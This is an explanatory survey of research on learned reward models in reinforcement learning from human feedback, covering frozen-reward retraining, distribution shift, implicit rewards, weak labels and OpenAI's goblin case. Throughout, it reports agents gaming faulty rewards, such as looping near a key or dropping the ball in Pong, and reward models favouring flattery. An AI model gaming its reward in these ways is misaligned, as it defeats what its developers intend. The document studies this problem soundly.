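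Ibarz and colleagues found that collecting labels throughout training did not always solve this problem. For each of their nine games, they took the reward model from the most successful run with the full 6,800 comparisons, froze it, and trained a new agent on it for 50 million steps.

The new agents did not do significantly better in any game than agents that had trained alongside a changing reward model. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, they did much worse. The predicted reward rose sharply while the true score fell, so the new agents were learning successfully from a faulty reward. The published curves show only one run per game, but the failures are more striking because the new agents trained on the best available reward models.

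Ibarz and colleagues attribute some of the loopholes to mistimed rewards. Each label was a comparison of whole 25-step clips, so a reward model could fit the labels while giving a reward slightly too early or too late. If it rewarded a character for approaching a key instead of picking it up, an agent could earn the reward repeatedly by approaching the key, stepping back and approaching again.

Fresh labels fixed such loopholes because evaluators could see the agent exploiting them in the clips they compared. Ibarz and colleagues picked these clips at random from the agent's latest play. If a trick takes up 0.1% of play, only about 0.2% of pairs include a clip of it, but if it spreads to 10% of play, 19% of pairs do. Evaluators can then rate those clips lower, and the refitted reward model stops giving the trick a high reward.

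This correction takes time because, when people did the labelling, new labels arrived about every six hours, or every 1.2 million steps. Even with online labels, the true score sometimes fell temporarily while the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels contained errors. But Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only with frozen reward models.

The repairs also depend on which loopholes the original agent found. A new agent explores differently and can find others, so a reward model from a successful training run can still fail to train a second agent.

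### Better agents, worse reward models

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, studied what makes retraining fail. Their main experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot. Its true reward is its forward speed minus a cost for large actions. The experiment had four steps:

1. A collecting agent trained alongside its reward model for 50 rounds. A program compared pairs of 50-step clips of the agent's behaviour, about 40 pairs per round and 2,000 in total. It chose between them with the probabilities of the Bradley-Terry model.
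2. The researchers varied how long the collecting agent trained between rounds. Its total training ranged from 1 million to 8 million steps, but the number of comparisons stayed at 2,000.
3. They froze each finished reward model and trained five new agents on it, using the same learning algorithm and random starting networks.
4. They scored the collecting agents and the new agents with the true reward. Each setting had ten collecting runs and therefore 50 new agents.

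With more training, the agents used to collect labels performed better, but new agents trained with their reward models performed worse. Judging the reward models by the collecting agents' performance would therefore have favored the ones least useful for retraining.

McKinney and colleagues suggest that the cause is the range of behaviour that was labelled. In the longest setting, which had 8 million steps in total, the collecting agent trained for 160,000 steps between rounds, compared with 20,000 in the shortest. Most clips in an example dataset from the longest setting had a high true reward, while those in one from the shortest covered the range of rewards more evenly. A reward model trained mainly on good running may learn little about how poor movement turns into good movement, which is what an untrained agent has to learn first.

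On the line, for example, if a collecting agent reaches 7 early on, most of its labels come from positions 6, 7 and 8. The reward model may then be wrong about whether position 1 is better than position 0. A new agent starting at 0 needs that information, even though the collecting agent no longer does.

Every setting had the same number of comparisons, so a shortage of labels cannot explain the difference. The evidence that the spread explains it is less direct, because the researchers did not vary the spread separately from the collecting agent's training. Replacing some of the later clips with early ones, while keeping the total at 2,000, would be a more direct test. The researchers also report only the new agents' true reward, which doesn't show whether these agents lacked guidance or exploited a loophole, as in Atari.

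A correct reward can also guide learning poorly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* reports language-model experiments in which a perfectly accurate reward model gave the starting policy's answers very similar scores. The policy improved much more slowly than it did with less accurate reward models whose scores varied more. A failed retraining test therefore points most clearly to a wrong reward when the predicted reward rises as the true reward falls.

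### High rewards in an unvisited room

A second experiment by McKinney and colleagues shows the errors directly. The environment was a 20-by-20 grid divided by a wall with a narrow gap. The agent earned rewards for staying in the "inside" room. The agents used to collect the 2,500 comparisons typically stayed there, so the comparisons often contained little information about the outside room.

In 20 runs, the researchers compared reward models that used one neural network with ensembles of five. Each network in an ensemble trained on its own random resample of the comparisons, and the reward was the average of the five normalised outputs.

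With a single network, some new agents did much better than the agents that had collected the labels, but almost as many did much worse, earning close to nothing. Some networks predicted very high rewards in the outside room, where they had few labels. When such a prediction exceeded every reward inside, the new agent's best policy was to leave. With the ensemble, every new agent did at least as well as its collecting agent. The collecting agents themselves performed about equally well with either type of reward model, so the problem couldn't be detected from their scores.

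Averaging helps because separate networks tend to make different errors where they lack data. Suppose the highest reward inside is 10, and a network's prediction for an outside cell follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5. Each of the nearly 200 cells in the outside room then has a 2.3% chance of a prediction above 10. If five networks err independently, their average has a standard deviation of 5/√5, or about 2.2, and the chance for each cell falls to about 4 in a million.

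Averaging can't remove an error that all the networks share. Five networks trained on the expert's walk from 5 to 7 might all learn "position minus 7", and their average would send the agent to 10 as well.

### Where the effect did not appear

In another small grid, with 10 by 10 cells and a reward in one corner, longer training of the collecting agent did not harm new agents. As training increased, both the collecting agents and the new agents improved and then levelled off, with the new agents slightly ahead. The EPIC distance between the learned and true rewards grew after 400,000 steps, but performance did not fall.

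McKinney and colleagues suggest that in such a simple world, a collecting agent either finds the best policy for its learned reward or explores so little that reward learning fails completely. That would make the gradual decline they saw in HalfCheetah unlikely. The results may also depend on how they obtained the new policies, which they calculated directly from the learned reward in both grids rather than training them by trial and error. If the HalfCheetah reward models failed because they guided policies poorly early in training, the grid experiments would not have revealed this problem.

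The experiments cover only simple tasks, and HalfCheetah's true reward is almost a linear function of the reward model's inputs. McKinney and colleagues caution that the failures in Atari may have a different cause. They also warn that using ensembles and training the collecting agent less may not help in larger systems.

### Is a good final policy enough?

McKinney and colleagues accept treating the reward model as only a tool for training, to be discarded once the policy works, when someone needs just a passable policy for the environment in which it trained. They would call this method preference-based policy learning, since it has not produced a reliable reward function.

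The reply is reasonable for a robot that does one fixed job. It is weaker if the engineer later wants a better learning algorithm, a different kind of agent or a new environment. It also fails if the original policy keeps training after the labelling stops, because its reward model is frozen in that case too.

Retraining failures also make the reward model less useful for understanding the agent. Leike and colleagues argue that someone who understands the reward function knows what the agent is optimising for. But the final reward model for Montezuma's Revenge gave high scores to exploits that the original agent did not use, so someone who inspected only that model could misunderstand how the agent behaved.

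### Retraining tests on language models

Few studies have run retraining tests on language models. There seems to be no equivalent of the HalfCheetah experiment, which fixed the number of labels and varied the skill of the policy that collected the data.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran the closest test in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, training a 410-million-parameter language model over four rounds. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 prompts twice, and a larger reward model evaluated the answers and provided the true reward. The researchers then trained a new reward model and used it to train a policy. In the main version, each policy started from the same model, which had been trained on example answers but not yet with reinforcement learning.

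In the first round, the true reward fell below zero once the policy moved beyond a KL divergence of about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at high divergences, even when the reward model used only the latest 1,000 comparisons, all between answers from an already trained policy. Mixing comparisons from different rounds without increasing their number helped only slightly more. Using all the comparisons from every round worked best. Averaging the reward models from different rounds was not significantly better than using the latest one. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

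These results show no sign that using labels on trained policies makes a reward model unsuitable for training a new policy. But Wolf and colleagues' policy could already write answers when training began, so it had a much easier start than a HalfCheetah agent, which begins untrained. The models were also small by current standards, and the labels did not come from people.

Fresh labels did not always rescue a policy that had already gone wrong. When each round continued from the previous policy instead of starting again, the average true reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. The policy's answers had become less varied, so reinforcement learning had fewer alternatives to reinforce. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) also found that earlier online methods collapsed after a number of batches. A small change to how the policy learned, combined with continued labelling,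 fixed the problem there.

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) compared frozen and updated rewards more directly. Its reward model learned to tell a stronger language model's demonstrations from the policy's own answers, using eight measured properties such as helpfulness, topic and length. A program could label each new answer as the policy's, so updating the reward needed no further human judgements. The table gives the share of non-tied comparisons that each trained policy won against the original model, as judged by another language model.

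| Properties and starting policy | Frozen reward | Updated reward |
|---|---|---|
| With length, original model | 67.0% | 72.1% |
| With length, fine-tuned on the demonstrations | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| Without length, original model | 83.2% | 84.6% |
| Without length, fine-tuned on the demonstrations | 83.7% | 84.6% |

The fine-tuned model had won 79.0% before any reinforcement learning, so training on the frozen reward that included length made it worse. Its average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, while the demonstrations averaged 532. When the researchers updated the reward with fresh labels, the average stayed near 648. Once they removed length from the reward, updating made almost no difference. In this experiment, fresh labels helped mainly by keeping the model from exploiting length, and removing length from the reward worked about as well.

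New answers are less useful if nobody judges them independently. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) updates a reward model on the policy's latest answers without new human labels. The method treats an answer as good if its score is above the average expected for that prompt, then trains the reward model to separate good answers from bad ones more clearly. Average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 76.0% to 77.3%, and policies trained on the improved reward model also did better. But the method has no independent way to recognise an overrated answer. On the line, it would treat position 10 as good because "position minus 7" scores it highly.

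A frozen reward can also work well. In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a language model and a *critic* together on maths problems. The critic, a network that predicts whether an answer will be correct, learned from about 560,000 answers that a program had checked. They then froze the critic and used its predictions as the only reward for further training.

With the raw predictions as the reward, the policy stopped reasoning, because the critic gave lower scores to longer answers even when they were equally correct. Correcting for length helped at first, but the policy later lost its gains. The researchers also set the reward to 1 for scores above a threshold and 0 otherwise, so raising a score further above the threshold did not increase the reward. With this change, the policy matched one trained on the program's verdicts. The policy came from the same training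 run as the critic, 100 steps earlier, so the critic had already learned from very similar answers. The result shows that a frozen reward can support further training of a familiar policy, but the experiment did not test an unfamiliar one.

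## How language reward models judge prompts and answers unlike their training data

The frozen critic could train a policy on maths problems because it had already learned from very similar answers. Most language reward models have to score less familiar material, which can differ from the labelled data in several ways:

- In a *prompt shift*, people ask different kinds of question. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained reward models to judge summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on summaries of news articles.
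- In an *answer shift*, the prompts stay the same but the answers come from a different source. In another test, Lin and colleagues kept the prompts of the UltraFeedback dataset and had Llama 3 8B write new answers.
- In a *difficulty shift*, the tasks are harder than the labelled ones. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, trained a reward model on easy Raven matrices, a type of pattern puzzle, and tested it on much harder ones.

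Reinforcement learning always causes some answer shift, because the policy's answers change as it trains. Prompt shifts come from users. A difficulty shift is a shift to harder prompts or better answers, so the mathematics of prompt and answer shifts already covers it, but it is harder to correct. If a reward model misjudges news summaries, engineers can pay people to label some, but they can't do this for tasks that no available evaluator can judge.

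Clymer and colleagues describe a possible way to train reward models for tasks that people can't judge reliably. Developers would train the model only on examples that people can check, and hope that its judgement carries over to the rest. Because success can't be measured on tasks that people can't judge, Clymer and colleagues suggest testing the idea on milder versions of the problem, such as training on simple maths questions and testing on university-level ones.

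For language models in general, researchers disagree about how well training on easy examples prepares a model for hard ones. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) cites Hase and colleagues (2024), who found that training on easy data worked almost as well as training on hard data for hard tests. It also cites Pikus and colleagues (2025), who found that the hardest examples brought the largest gains and easy ones brought very little.

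### What pretraining contributes

The reward networks for simulated robots learned about good behaviour only from their labels. A language reward model also has what its starting model learned from text, and the preference labels add very little to that knowledge.

A language model computes a long list of numbers, called a *representation*, for any piece of text. Texts with similar meanings tend to have similar representations. To make a reward model, engineers usually replace the language model's last layer with one that multiplies each number in the representation by a weight and adds up the results to get the reward.

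Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, worked out how training on one labelled pair changes the reward of some other answer. If only the last layer changes, then

change in reward = k × (h · h_good − h · h_bad)

Here h is the representation of the other answer, and h_good and h_bad are those of the preferred and rejected answers. The dot means multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the products. The factor k is always positive and is larger when the model was further from ranking the pair correctly.

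Suppose representations had only two entries, the first for whether an answer is correct and the second for whether it is about programming. A correct Python answer is (1, 1) and a faulty one is (0, 1). After training on this pair, the reward of a correct history answer, (1, 0), rises by k × (1 − 0) = k, while the reward of a wrong one, (0, 0), does not change. The reward model now scores the correct history answer higher, although no label was about history.

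In this way, shared features can connect answers that no label compares. But the first entry might instead measure whether an answer sounds as if a competent writer wrote it. The reward model would fit the Python labels equally well, but it would then prefer a wrong answer about history to a correct one if the wrong answer sounded more competent. Pretraining supplies the features, including the leanings that Christian and colleagues traced to the starting model. A narrow set of labels may not determine which of these features the reward model uses.

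### From Python to US history

Clymer and colleagues built 69 distribution shifts to study how language reward models generalise. Each example has an instruction and two answers, and the reward model must pick the answer that follows the instruction better. Most of the experiments used LLaMA-30B, a 30-billion-parameter model from Meta.

After training on Python programming instructions, LLaMA-30B picked the better answer to 84% of questions about US history. To judge such a result, it helps to know how well the model could have done. The researchers therefore defined a measure called *elicitation*:

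elicitation = accuracy on the new task after training on the old one / accuracy on the new task after training on the new one

They estimated the denominator by training on up to 650 examples of the new task and taking the best result from seven training methods. Elicitation from Python to US history was 87%, which implies a denominator of about 97%. The model was evidently capable of scoring above 84% on US history, and the Python examples brought out most of that capability but not all of it.

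Elicitation can make a result look better than it is, since guessing would score 50/97, or 52%. The denominator can also be too high if the 650 examples teach the model a new skill. This probably happened with some logic puzzles, where a much smaller LLaMA model reached 99% after training.

A stricter version of this measure subtracts the accuracy the model could reach without preference training. This baseline comes from choosing the answer with lower *perplexity*, meaning the one that is more predictable under the original language model. If this rule had scored 80% on US history, training on Python would have added only (84 − 80)/97, or about 4%. Standard training added 7% on average across the shifts between distant tasks. Much of the apparent transfer was therefore already present in the original model's predictions of which answers are plausible.

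### Answers that resemble internet text

Most of the 69 shifts only made the test data less like the training data, for example by changing the subject or the language. The others tested whether the reward model had learned to recognise instruction-following or something that usually accompanies it. In one simplified example, the prompt asks for the name of an animal that barks and forbids capital letters, but mentions that an answer in capitals would earn $100. Reward models trained on ordinary instructions often gave a higher score to the answer that broke the instruction.

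The table gives LLaMA-30B's accuracy on four of these tests. The last column is the denominator of elicitation, so it shows how accurate the model could be with suitable examples.

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | Accuracy after training on suitable examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Instructions that mention a prize for disobeying | 46% | 92% |
| Python | Questions that ask for a wrong answer | 42% | 95% |
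| Python | Questions that invite common misconceptions | 59% | 94% |
| Raven matrices | Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer | 13% | 100% |

At 13%, the reward model chose the tempting mistake far more often than chance, so a lack of ability does not explain the low scores. Clymer and colleagues conclude that reward models learn to favour the kind of person whose writing is common on the internet, someone helpful and knowledgeable who also makes typical human mistakes and wants the $100.

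The comparison with predictability partly supports this. Across the shifts, reward models tended to do better where the predictable answer was more often correct, with a correlation of 0.7. They chose the predictable answer on 70% of the test examples and the correct answer on 66%.

How closely the reward models followed the rule correlated only weakly (0.2) with how well it had worked in training. This gives little support to the idea that they learned the rule itself because it was often right in their training data. The researchers suggest instead that reward models learn features common in internet text, such as an agreeable manner, more easily than rare ones, though they describe their evidence for this as weak.

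Larger models did better on tasks unlike their training data but not on the tests for particular mistakes, and their errors matched those of the predictability rule more closely. The models ranged only from 3 to 30 billion parameters, and all are now old.

### The fifteen hardest shifts

The researchers collected 15 difficult and varied shifts into a benchmark and compared seven training methods on them. Standard training, which adjusts a small set of added weights, improved on the predictability rule by 4% on the stricter measure, and the best method, Mass Mean Shift, improved on it by 12%. Reaching the model's full estimated ability would have required an improvement of about 48%.

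Mass Mean Shift averages the model's internal activity over good answers and over bad ones, and uses the direction from the bad average to the good one as a measure of quality. When the training and test examples were of the same kind, it was 86% accurate, against 94% for standard training. Choosing between the two by held-out accuracy would again have meant choosing the worse method for unfamiliar data. But even Mass Mean Shift was close to chance or below it on 6 of the 15 shifts, so the direction it found often had little to do with following instructions.

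In one of the 15 shifts, the better answer was always the shorter one in the training pairs and always the longer one in the test pairs. Judging by the published scores, standard training ranked nearly every test pair wrongly, while Mass Mean Shift ranked about 60% correctly. The standard reward model still preferred short answers when pairs with longer good answers were added, up to 10% of the training data, perhaps because it memorised those pairs instead of learning not to rely on length.

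For most of the shifts tested this way, a few examples of the new kind were enough to change how the reward model generalised. Replacing 6 of the 650 training examples changed it completely, including on a test of flattery. This is encouraging for engineers who know which shift to expect and can label examples of it.

Clymer and colleagues note that a reward model used to train a policy would have to generalise well in the worst case, not just on average.

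Newer reward models still have trouble judging which answer suits a particular prompt. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) generated four answers in different styles for each prompt, then wrote new prompts that each made only one of the four suitable. The best of 24 leading reward models picked the suitable answer 49.27% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. A reward model that ranked the four answers the same way for every prompt would fail this test, because the suitable answer changes with the prompt.

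Fixed collections of labelled pairs can miss such failures. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a large pool of unlabelled prompts to find cases on which two reward models disagree strongly, and a separate judge decides only those cases. The method needs few labels and revealed systematic failures in generalisation, but it cannot find errors that both reward models share.

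### The reward implied by a policy

The best known method for training a policy directly on comparisons is *direct preference optimisation* (DPO). It has no separate reward model, but the resulting policy implies a reward. Reversing the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives

implicit reward = β × log(policy's probability / reference model's probability)

up to a constant that is the same for every answer to a prompt.

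An *explicit reward model* computes its reward with the extra layer described above. Engineers can train both kinds from the same language model, with the same labels and loss, so comparing them shows how much the form of the reward matters.

Lin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit reward models from three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. They trained each reward model on one of three preference datasets, then tested it on held-out pairs from that dataset and on five other datasets. The explicit model was more accurate in 52% of the comparisons on held-out pairs, which is practically a tie, and in more than 90% of those on the other datasets. The implicit models' accuracy was 3% lower on average under distribution shift, and 7% lower in the worst case. Explicit models also did better in the controlled tests with news articles and with new answers.

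The difference affected the trained policies. The researchers trained a 2-billion-parameter model for two more rounds of DPO, in which a reward model labelled the policy's new answers to new prompts. Before these rounds, the policy's answers beat GPT-4's 10.1% of the time. Afterwards, they beat GPT-4's 13.9% of the time with labels from the explicit reward model and 11.1% with labels from the implicit one.

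### Why the two kinds generalise differently

An implicit reward model can evidently learn to recognise solutions without learning to write them. Razin and colleagues found this when they tested the proposed explanation that an implicit model has a harder job because it must learn to do both. They used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Recognising such a route is believed to be much easier than finding one. After training, the implicit model distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model, but it could not produce a single correct route.

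One proposed explanation is that implicit reward models depend more on exact wording than explicit ones do. An explicit model scores the representation of the whole answer, so a paraphrase with a similar representation receives a similar reward. An implicit model adds up the log-probabilities of particular tokens. The probabilities of all possible tokens at each position must add up to 1, so making "yes" more likely can make "sure" less likely, even though the two mean the same thing.

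In the simplest case, each answer is one token and the representations are fixed. Suppose the labels prefer "yes" to "no". Training raises the raw score of "yes" and lowers that of "no", but leaves the raw scores of "sure" and "nope" alone. Because probabilities must sum to one, those of "sure" and "nope" can still change, but only by the same factor. Their implicit rewards therefore remain equal and can't be used to rank them. An explicit reward model can rank them correctly if "sure" has a representation like that of "yes".

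With longer answers, the implicit models did worse than chance on paraphrases. The researchers wrote four answers that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, then trained explicit and implicit models to prefer agreement. Both kinds ranked the original answers perfectly, but on paraphrases the explicit models were right 100% of the time and the implicit models about 2%.

Larger experiments used six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each figure is an average accuracy.

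| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Held-out pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | The same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Maths | Held-out pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Maths | Maths from another dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Neither explicit nor implicit models are better under every shift. The explanation predicts the explicit models' advantage on reworded answers, but it doesn't explain why the implicit models are 10 points ahead on maths and code after training on chat, a question Razin and colleagues leave open. Lin and colleagues tested chat, instructions and summaries but not code or reasoning, which may be why the implicit models almost never won in their tests.

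The explicit models also lost almost 9 points when GPT-4.1 paraphrased or translated the answers, although this should hardly change which answer is better. After training on maths, both kinds of model did little better than chance on chat and code. Pretraining makes transfer between subjects possible, but these results are far below the 84% that LLaMA-30B achieved when transferring from Python to history.

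### Strong reward models with weak teachers

People may one day have to judge answers from models that know more than they do. To imitate this situation, researchers let a small model label data for a larger one, an approach called *weak-to-strong generalisation*. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, tested whether the larger model's judgement survives a change of dataset:

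1. They split the training pairs of one preference dataset in half and trained a small reward model, the teacher, on the original labels of the first half.
2. The teacher labelled the second half with probabilities, such as a 70% chance that A is better than B.
3. A larger reward model, the student, trained only on the teacher's labels.
4. They tested the student on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on two other datasets with the same broad aim, without any further training.

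Three of the datasets were about helpfulness and three about avoiding harm. The researchers used a 1-billion-parameter Llama teacher and a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen teacher, each paired with an 8-billion-parameter student from the same family. They compared the students with models of the same size trained on the original labels. The table shows how many percentage points less accurate the students were.

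| Training method | Shortfall on the same dataset | Shortfall on other datasets | Part of the latter due to weak labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training on the teacher's labels | 1.01 | 6.37 | 1.15 |
| Extra encouragement to make confident predictions | 1.56 | 6.27 | 1.05 |
| SEAM: the large model writes reasons, the small one picks the label | 8.73 | 8.05 | 2.83 |
| ANCHOR: a penalty for changing the representations | −0.11 | 5.45 | 0.23 |

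In this experiment, a student given plain training almost matched a model trained on the original labels when the dataset stayed the same. On other datasets the shortfall was six times as large, and much more of it came from using labels from a different dataset than from errors in the weak labels. A student with perfect labels from the first dataset would still have fallen short by 5.22 points, which is the amount left in every row after subtracting the effect of weak labels.

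With plain training, the students were more accurate than their teachers in 22 of the 24 tests on other datasets, tied in one and fell 0.04 points short in the other. A developer would still prefer the student to the teacher, but it would be a mistake to expect the near-perfect result from the first dataset to hold elsewhere.

ANCHOR builds on the idea that transfer depends on pretrained representations. During training, it penalises differences between the student's representation of each answer and the original language model's. With Llama trained on HelpSteer3 and tested on Anthropic's helpfulness data, the plain student scored 1.46 points above its teacher, and the ANCHOR student scored 8.19 above. With Qwen, however, the ANCHOR student scored 2.61 points below its teacher on the same datasets. Changing the strength of the penalty or the layer it applied to did not fix this.

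These datasets differ in their prompts, their answers and the rules their annotators followed, and Le and colleagues did not separate the effects of these differences. Some of the 5.22 points may therefore reflect disagreement between annotators about what counts as helpful. If two groups of annotators would label the same pair differently, no reward model can match both sets of labels, however well it generalises. The earlier test of prompt shift avoided this problem by using the same annotators for Reddit posts and news articles.

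### From ranking answers to training a policy

The comparisons above mostly measure how often a reward model ranks fixed pairs correctly. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports results from training policies for creative writing with *generative reward models*, which are language models that write out their verdicts. The reward models had 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and the policies had 0.6 to 8 billion. A separate reference judge measured the policies' real gains.

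Making a judge larger generally made it more useful, even when it was already larger than the policy. But a judge's accuracy on fixed tests did not reliably predict its usefulness. Judges saved partway through their own training could produce better policies than the finished versions. Judges that gave only a verdict usually sustained higher quality than judges that reasoned first.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

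A small error in a reward can spread through a policy, as happened with ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models began to mention mythical creatures so often. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4.

ChatGPT let users choose a personality, such as "Nerdy". The Nerdy system prompt, the hidden instructions that precede a conversation, asked for playful language and enthusiasm for science. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so the average Nerdy response had about 78 times as many mentions as the average non-Nerdy response.

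To find the cause, OpenAI compared reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward for the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets audited.

This percentage is a share of datasets, and the size of the advantage is not public. The advantage could have been small. Under the formula for a KL-penalised policy, with β at 0.1, an advantage of 0.37 points multiplies the odds of an answer by about 40. Creature references in Nerdy responses rose by 3,881.4% between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which is also a factor of about 40. The comparison is only an illustration, because OpenAI has not published its training settings.

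The reward's error is harder to classify. OpenAI says that a single "little goblin" could be harmless or even charming. An evaluator comparing two answers might reasonably prefer the one with the goblin, and might do so every time. The joke becomes a fault only when it recurs across many answers, and labels on single answers cannot record that repetition. More labels of the same kind might even have strengthened the preference.

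OpenAI also does not explain how it produced the Nerdy reward. The reward could have come from a model trained on human labels or from a language model following written instructions. The case is therefore good evidence that a production system's reward can favour an irrelevant feature, but weaker evidence about how labels lead to such errors.

### How the habit spread

The Nerdy reward scored only answers given with the Nerdy prompt, but mentions of the creatures rose during training in nearly the same proportion with and without it. For example, if mentions rose from 0.8% to 8% of answers with the prompt, they might have risen from 0.01% to 0.1% without it. The reward's preference for creatures explains the increase with the prompt, while the increase without it comes from how the policy generalised.

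Like the agent that ran past the coin, the policy carried a habit into situations where nothing rewarded it. The cases differ, though, because the coin agent's reward was correct and using a favourite word is hardly a goal.

OpenAI describes two ways the habit could have spread. First, the same network produces answers with and without the prompt, so a change for one can affect the other. Second, OpenAI reuses its models' outputs as examples for later training, and a search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many that contained goblins and gremlins. Training on these examples could pass the habit to a new model even if it was never rewarded there.

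The parallel rise during training fits the first route, but another reward that slightly favoured creatures in all conditions would produce the same pattern. GPT-5.5 fits the second route, because it mentioned creatures more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality. However, its training began before OpenAI found the cause, so the reward itself may also have contributed.

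OpenAI's repairs do not separate the two routes either. In March 2026 it retired the personality, and it also removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of the training data. For GPT-5.5, it added an instruction about creatures to the prompt of its coding agent, Codex. The instruction suppresses the habit without removing it from the model. Separating the routes would require training several copies of one model, with and without the Nerdy reward and with and without the data filtering.

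The habit also spread less evenly in use than during training. *ChatGPT has a goblin problem* (Northeastern Global News, 2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart that breaks down the change between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 by personality. References rose by 737.3% for "Quirky" and 452.9% for "Cynical", but hardly changed or fell slightly for "Professional" and "Efficient". The habit may have spread mainly to styles that resemble the Nerdy one, or the instructions for a businesslike style may have suppressed it. The two models also differed in other ways, so the chart alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

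OpenAI could trace this error because it involved a few unusual words that a simple search can find. *The goblins are the paperclips*, an essay posted about a week after OpenAI's account, argues that most errors of this kind would be harder to notice, such as a shift in how often a model uses its tools or in how it frames an ambiguous question. This is convincing, since even the goblins went unexplained for months. The essay's further claim that these less visible errors are probably much more common than the visible ones is a guess, because nobody has counted them.

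## Wrong, biased and unrepresentative labels

Wider coverage helps only if the extra labels are right. Evaluators and programs that check answers both make mistakes, and evaluators also disagree with one another and prefer things the designers do not want. The harm depends largely on whether an error is random or systematic. Random errors are equally likely on any label, while systematic errors depend on some feature of the behaviour, such as agreement with the user, which a policy can learn to produce.

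### Random errors

Suppose A's true reward is 2 points above B's, so evaluators who follow the Bradley-Terry model prefer A 88% of the time. If somebody flips 10% of the labels at random, A keeps 90% of its wins and gains 10% of B's:

0.9 × 88% + 0.1 × 12% = 80%

A reward model fitted to these labels infers a gap of about 1.4 instead of 2. A still ranks above B, as it would at any flip rate below 50%. Larger gaps shrink more:

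| True gap | True preference for A | Preference after 10% flips | Inferred gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 68% | 0.8 |
| 2 | 88% | 80% | 1.4 |
| 5 | 99% | 89% | 2.1 |

This uneven shrinking can change the order of two answers that evaluators never compared directly. Suppose answers W, X, Y and Z have true rewards of 0, 2, 4 and 5, and evaluators compare only W with X, X with Y, and W with Z. If W's inferred reward is set to 0, Y's is 1.4 + 1.4 = 2.8 and Z's is only 2.1, so Z ranks below Y even though it is the best answer. Engineers can prevent this by building the error rate into the model, as Christiano and colleagues did when they assumed that 10% of evaluators' choices were random.

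Random errors also make labels less informative. When two answers are nearly equal in quality, randomly flipping 10% of the labels moves the observed preference a fifth closer to 50%, so it takes about 1.6 times as many comparisons to detect the difference as reliably. More labels can in principle make up for this loss, but noisy preferences still damaged the policies in Tien and colleagues' robot tasks.

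### Systematic errors

Now suppose a correct answer has a true reward of 2, and a wrong answer that flatters the user has a true reward of 1. Evaluators enjoy the flattery and overrate the second answer by 1.5 points. They therefore compare 2 with 2.5 and choose the wrong answer 62% of the time. Collecting 10,000 more labels from the same evaluators would only measure the 62% more precisely.

If β is 0.5 and two answers start out equally likely, training on the true reward would produce the correct answer 88% of the time, while training on the learned reward would produce it 27% of the time.

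Choosing between reward models by their accuracy on a held-out test can select the worse one if the test labels come from the same evaluators as the training labels. Suppose these evaluators prefer a flattering answer to a better one 62% of the time. A reward model that ranks the flattering answer higher then agrees with 62% of the test labels on this pair, while one that has learned the true reward agrees with 38%.

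### Human evaluators in Atari

Most of the Atari experiments used labels that a program computed from the game score, but Ibarz and colleagues also hired people to label clips. These contractors had no background in reinforcement learning and were told to judge only the outcome visible in each clip. Agents trained on their labels did better than agents trained on the program's labels in one game, Beamrider, and clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. The two groups of agents performed similarly in most of the other games.

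The human evaluators tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. They may have meant to encourage exploration, but their preferences created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", which trapped the agent in repetitive, fruitless behaviour.

The theory of reward shaping suggests how incomplete labels can produce a reward that an agent can exploit. Suppose an agent moves along a line from 0 to 10, with its goal at 7. Evaluators prefer clips in which it moves towards the goal, and the reward model learns to give 1 point for each such step and nothing for other steps. The agent can then walk to 7 and repeatedly step away and back, earning another point each time it returns. A potential-based reward would subtract a point when the agent stepped away, but evaluators who compare short clips may never express the need for that penalty.

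Other errors reflected a different idea of the task. In Montezuma's Revenge, the evaluators marked down deaths, which the game score does not punish, and the resulting policy was passive. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points. Under the learned reward, the agent could sometimes gain by dropping the ball to get an easy hit when play restarted. Marking down deaths might be defensible, since a player may reasonably dislike dying, but someone who wants to see the ball hit would not want the agent to drop it on purpose.

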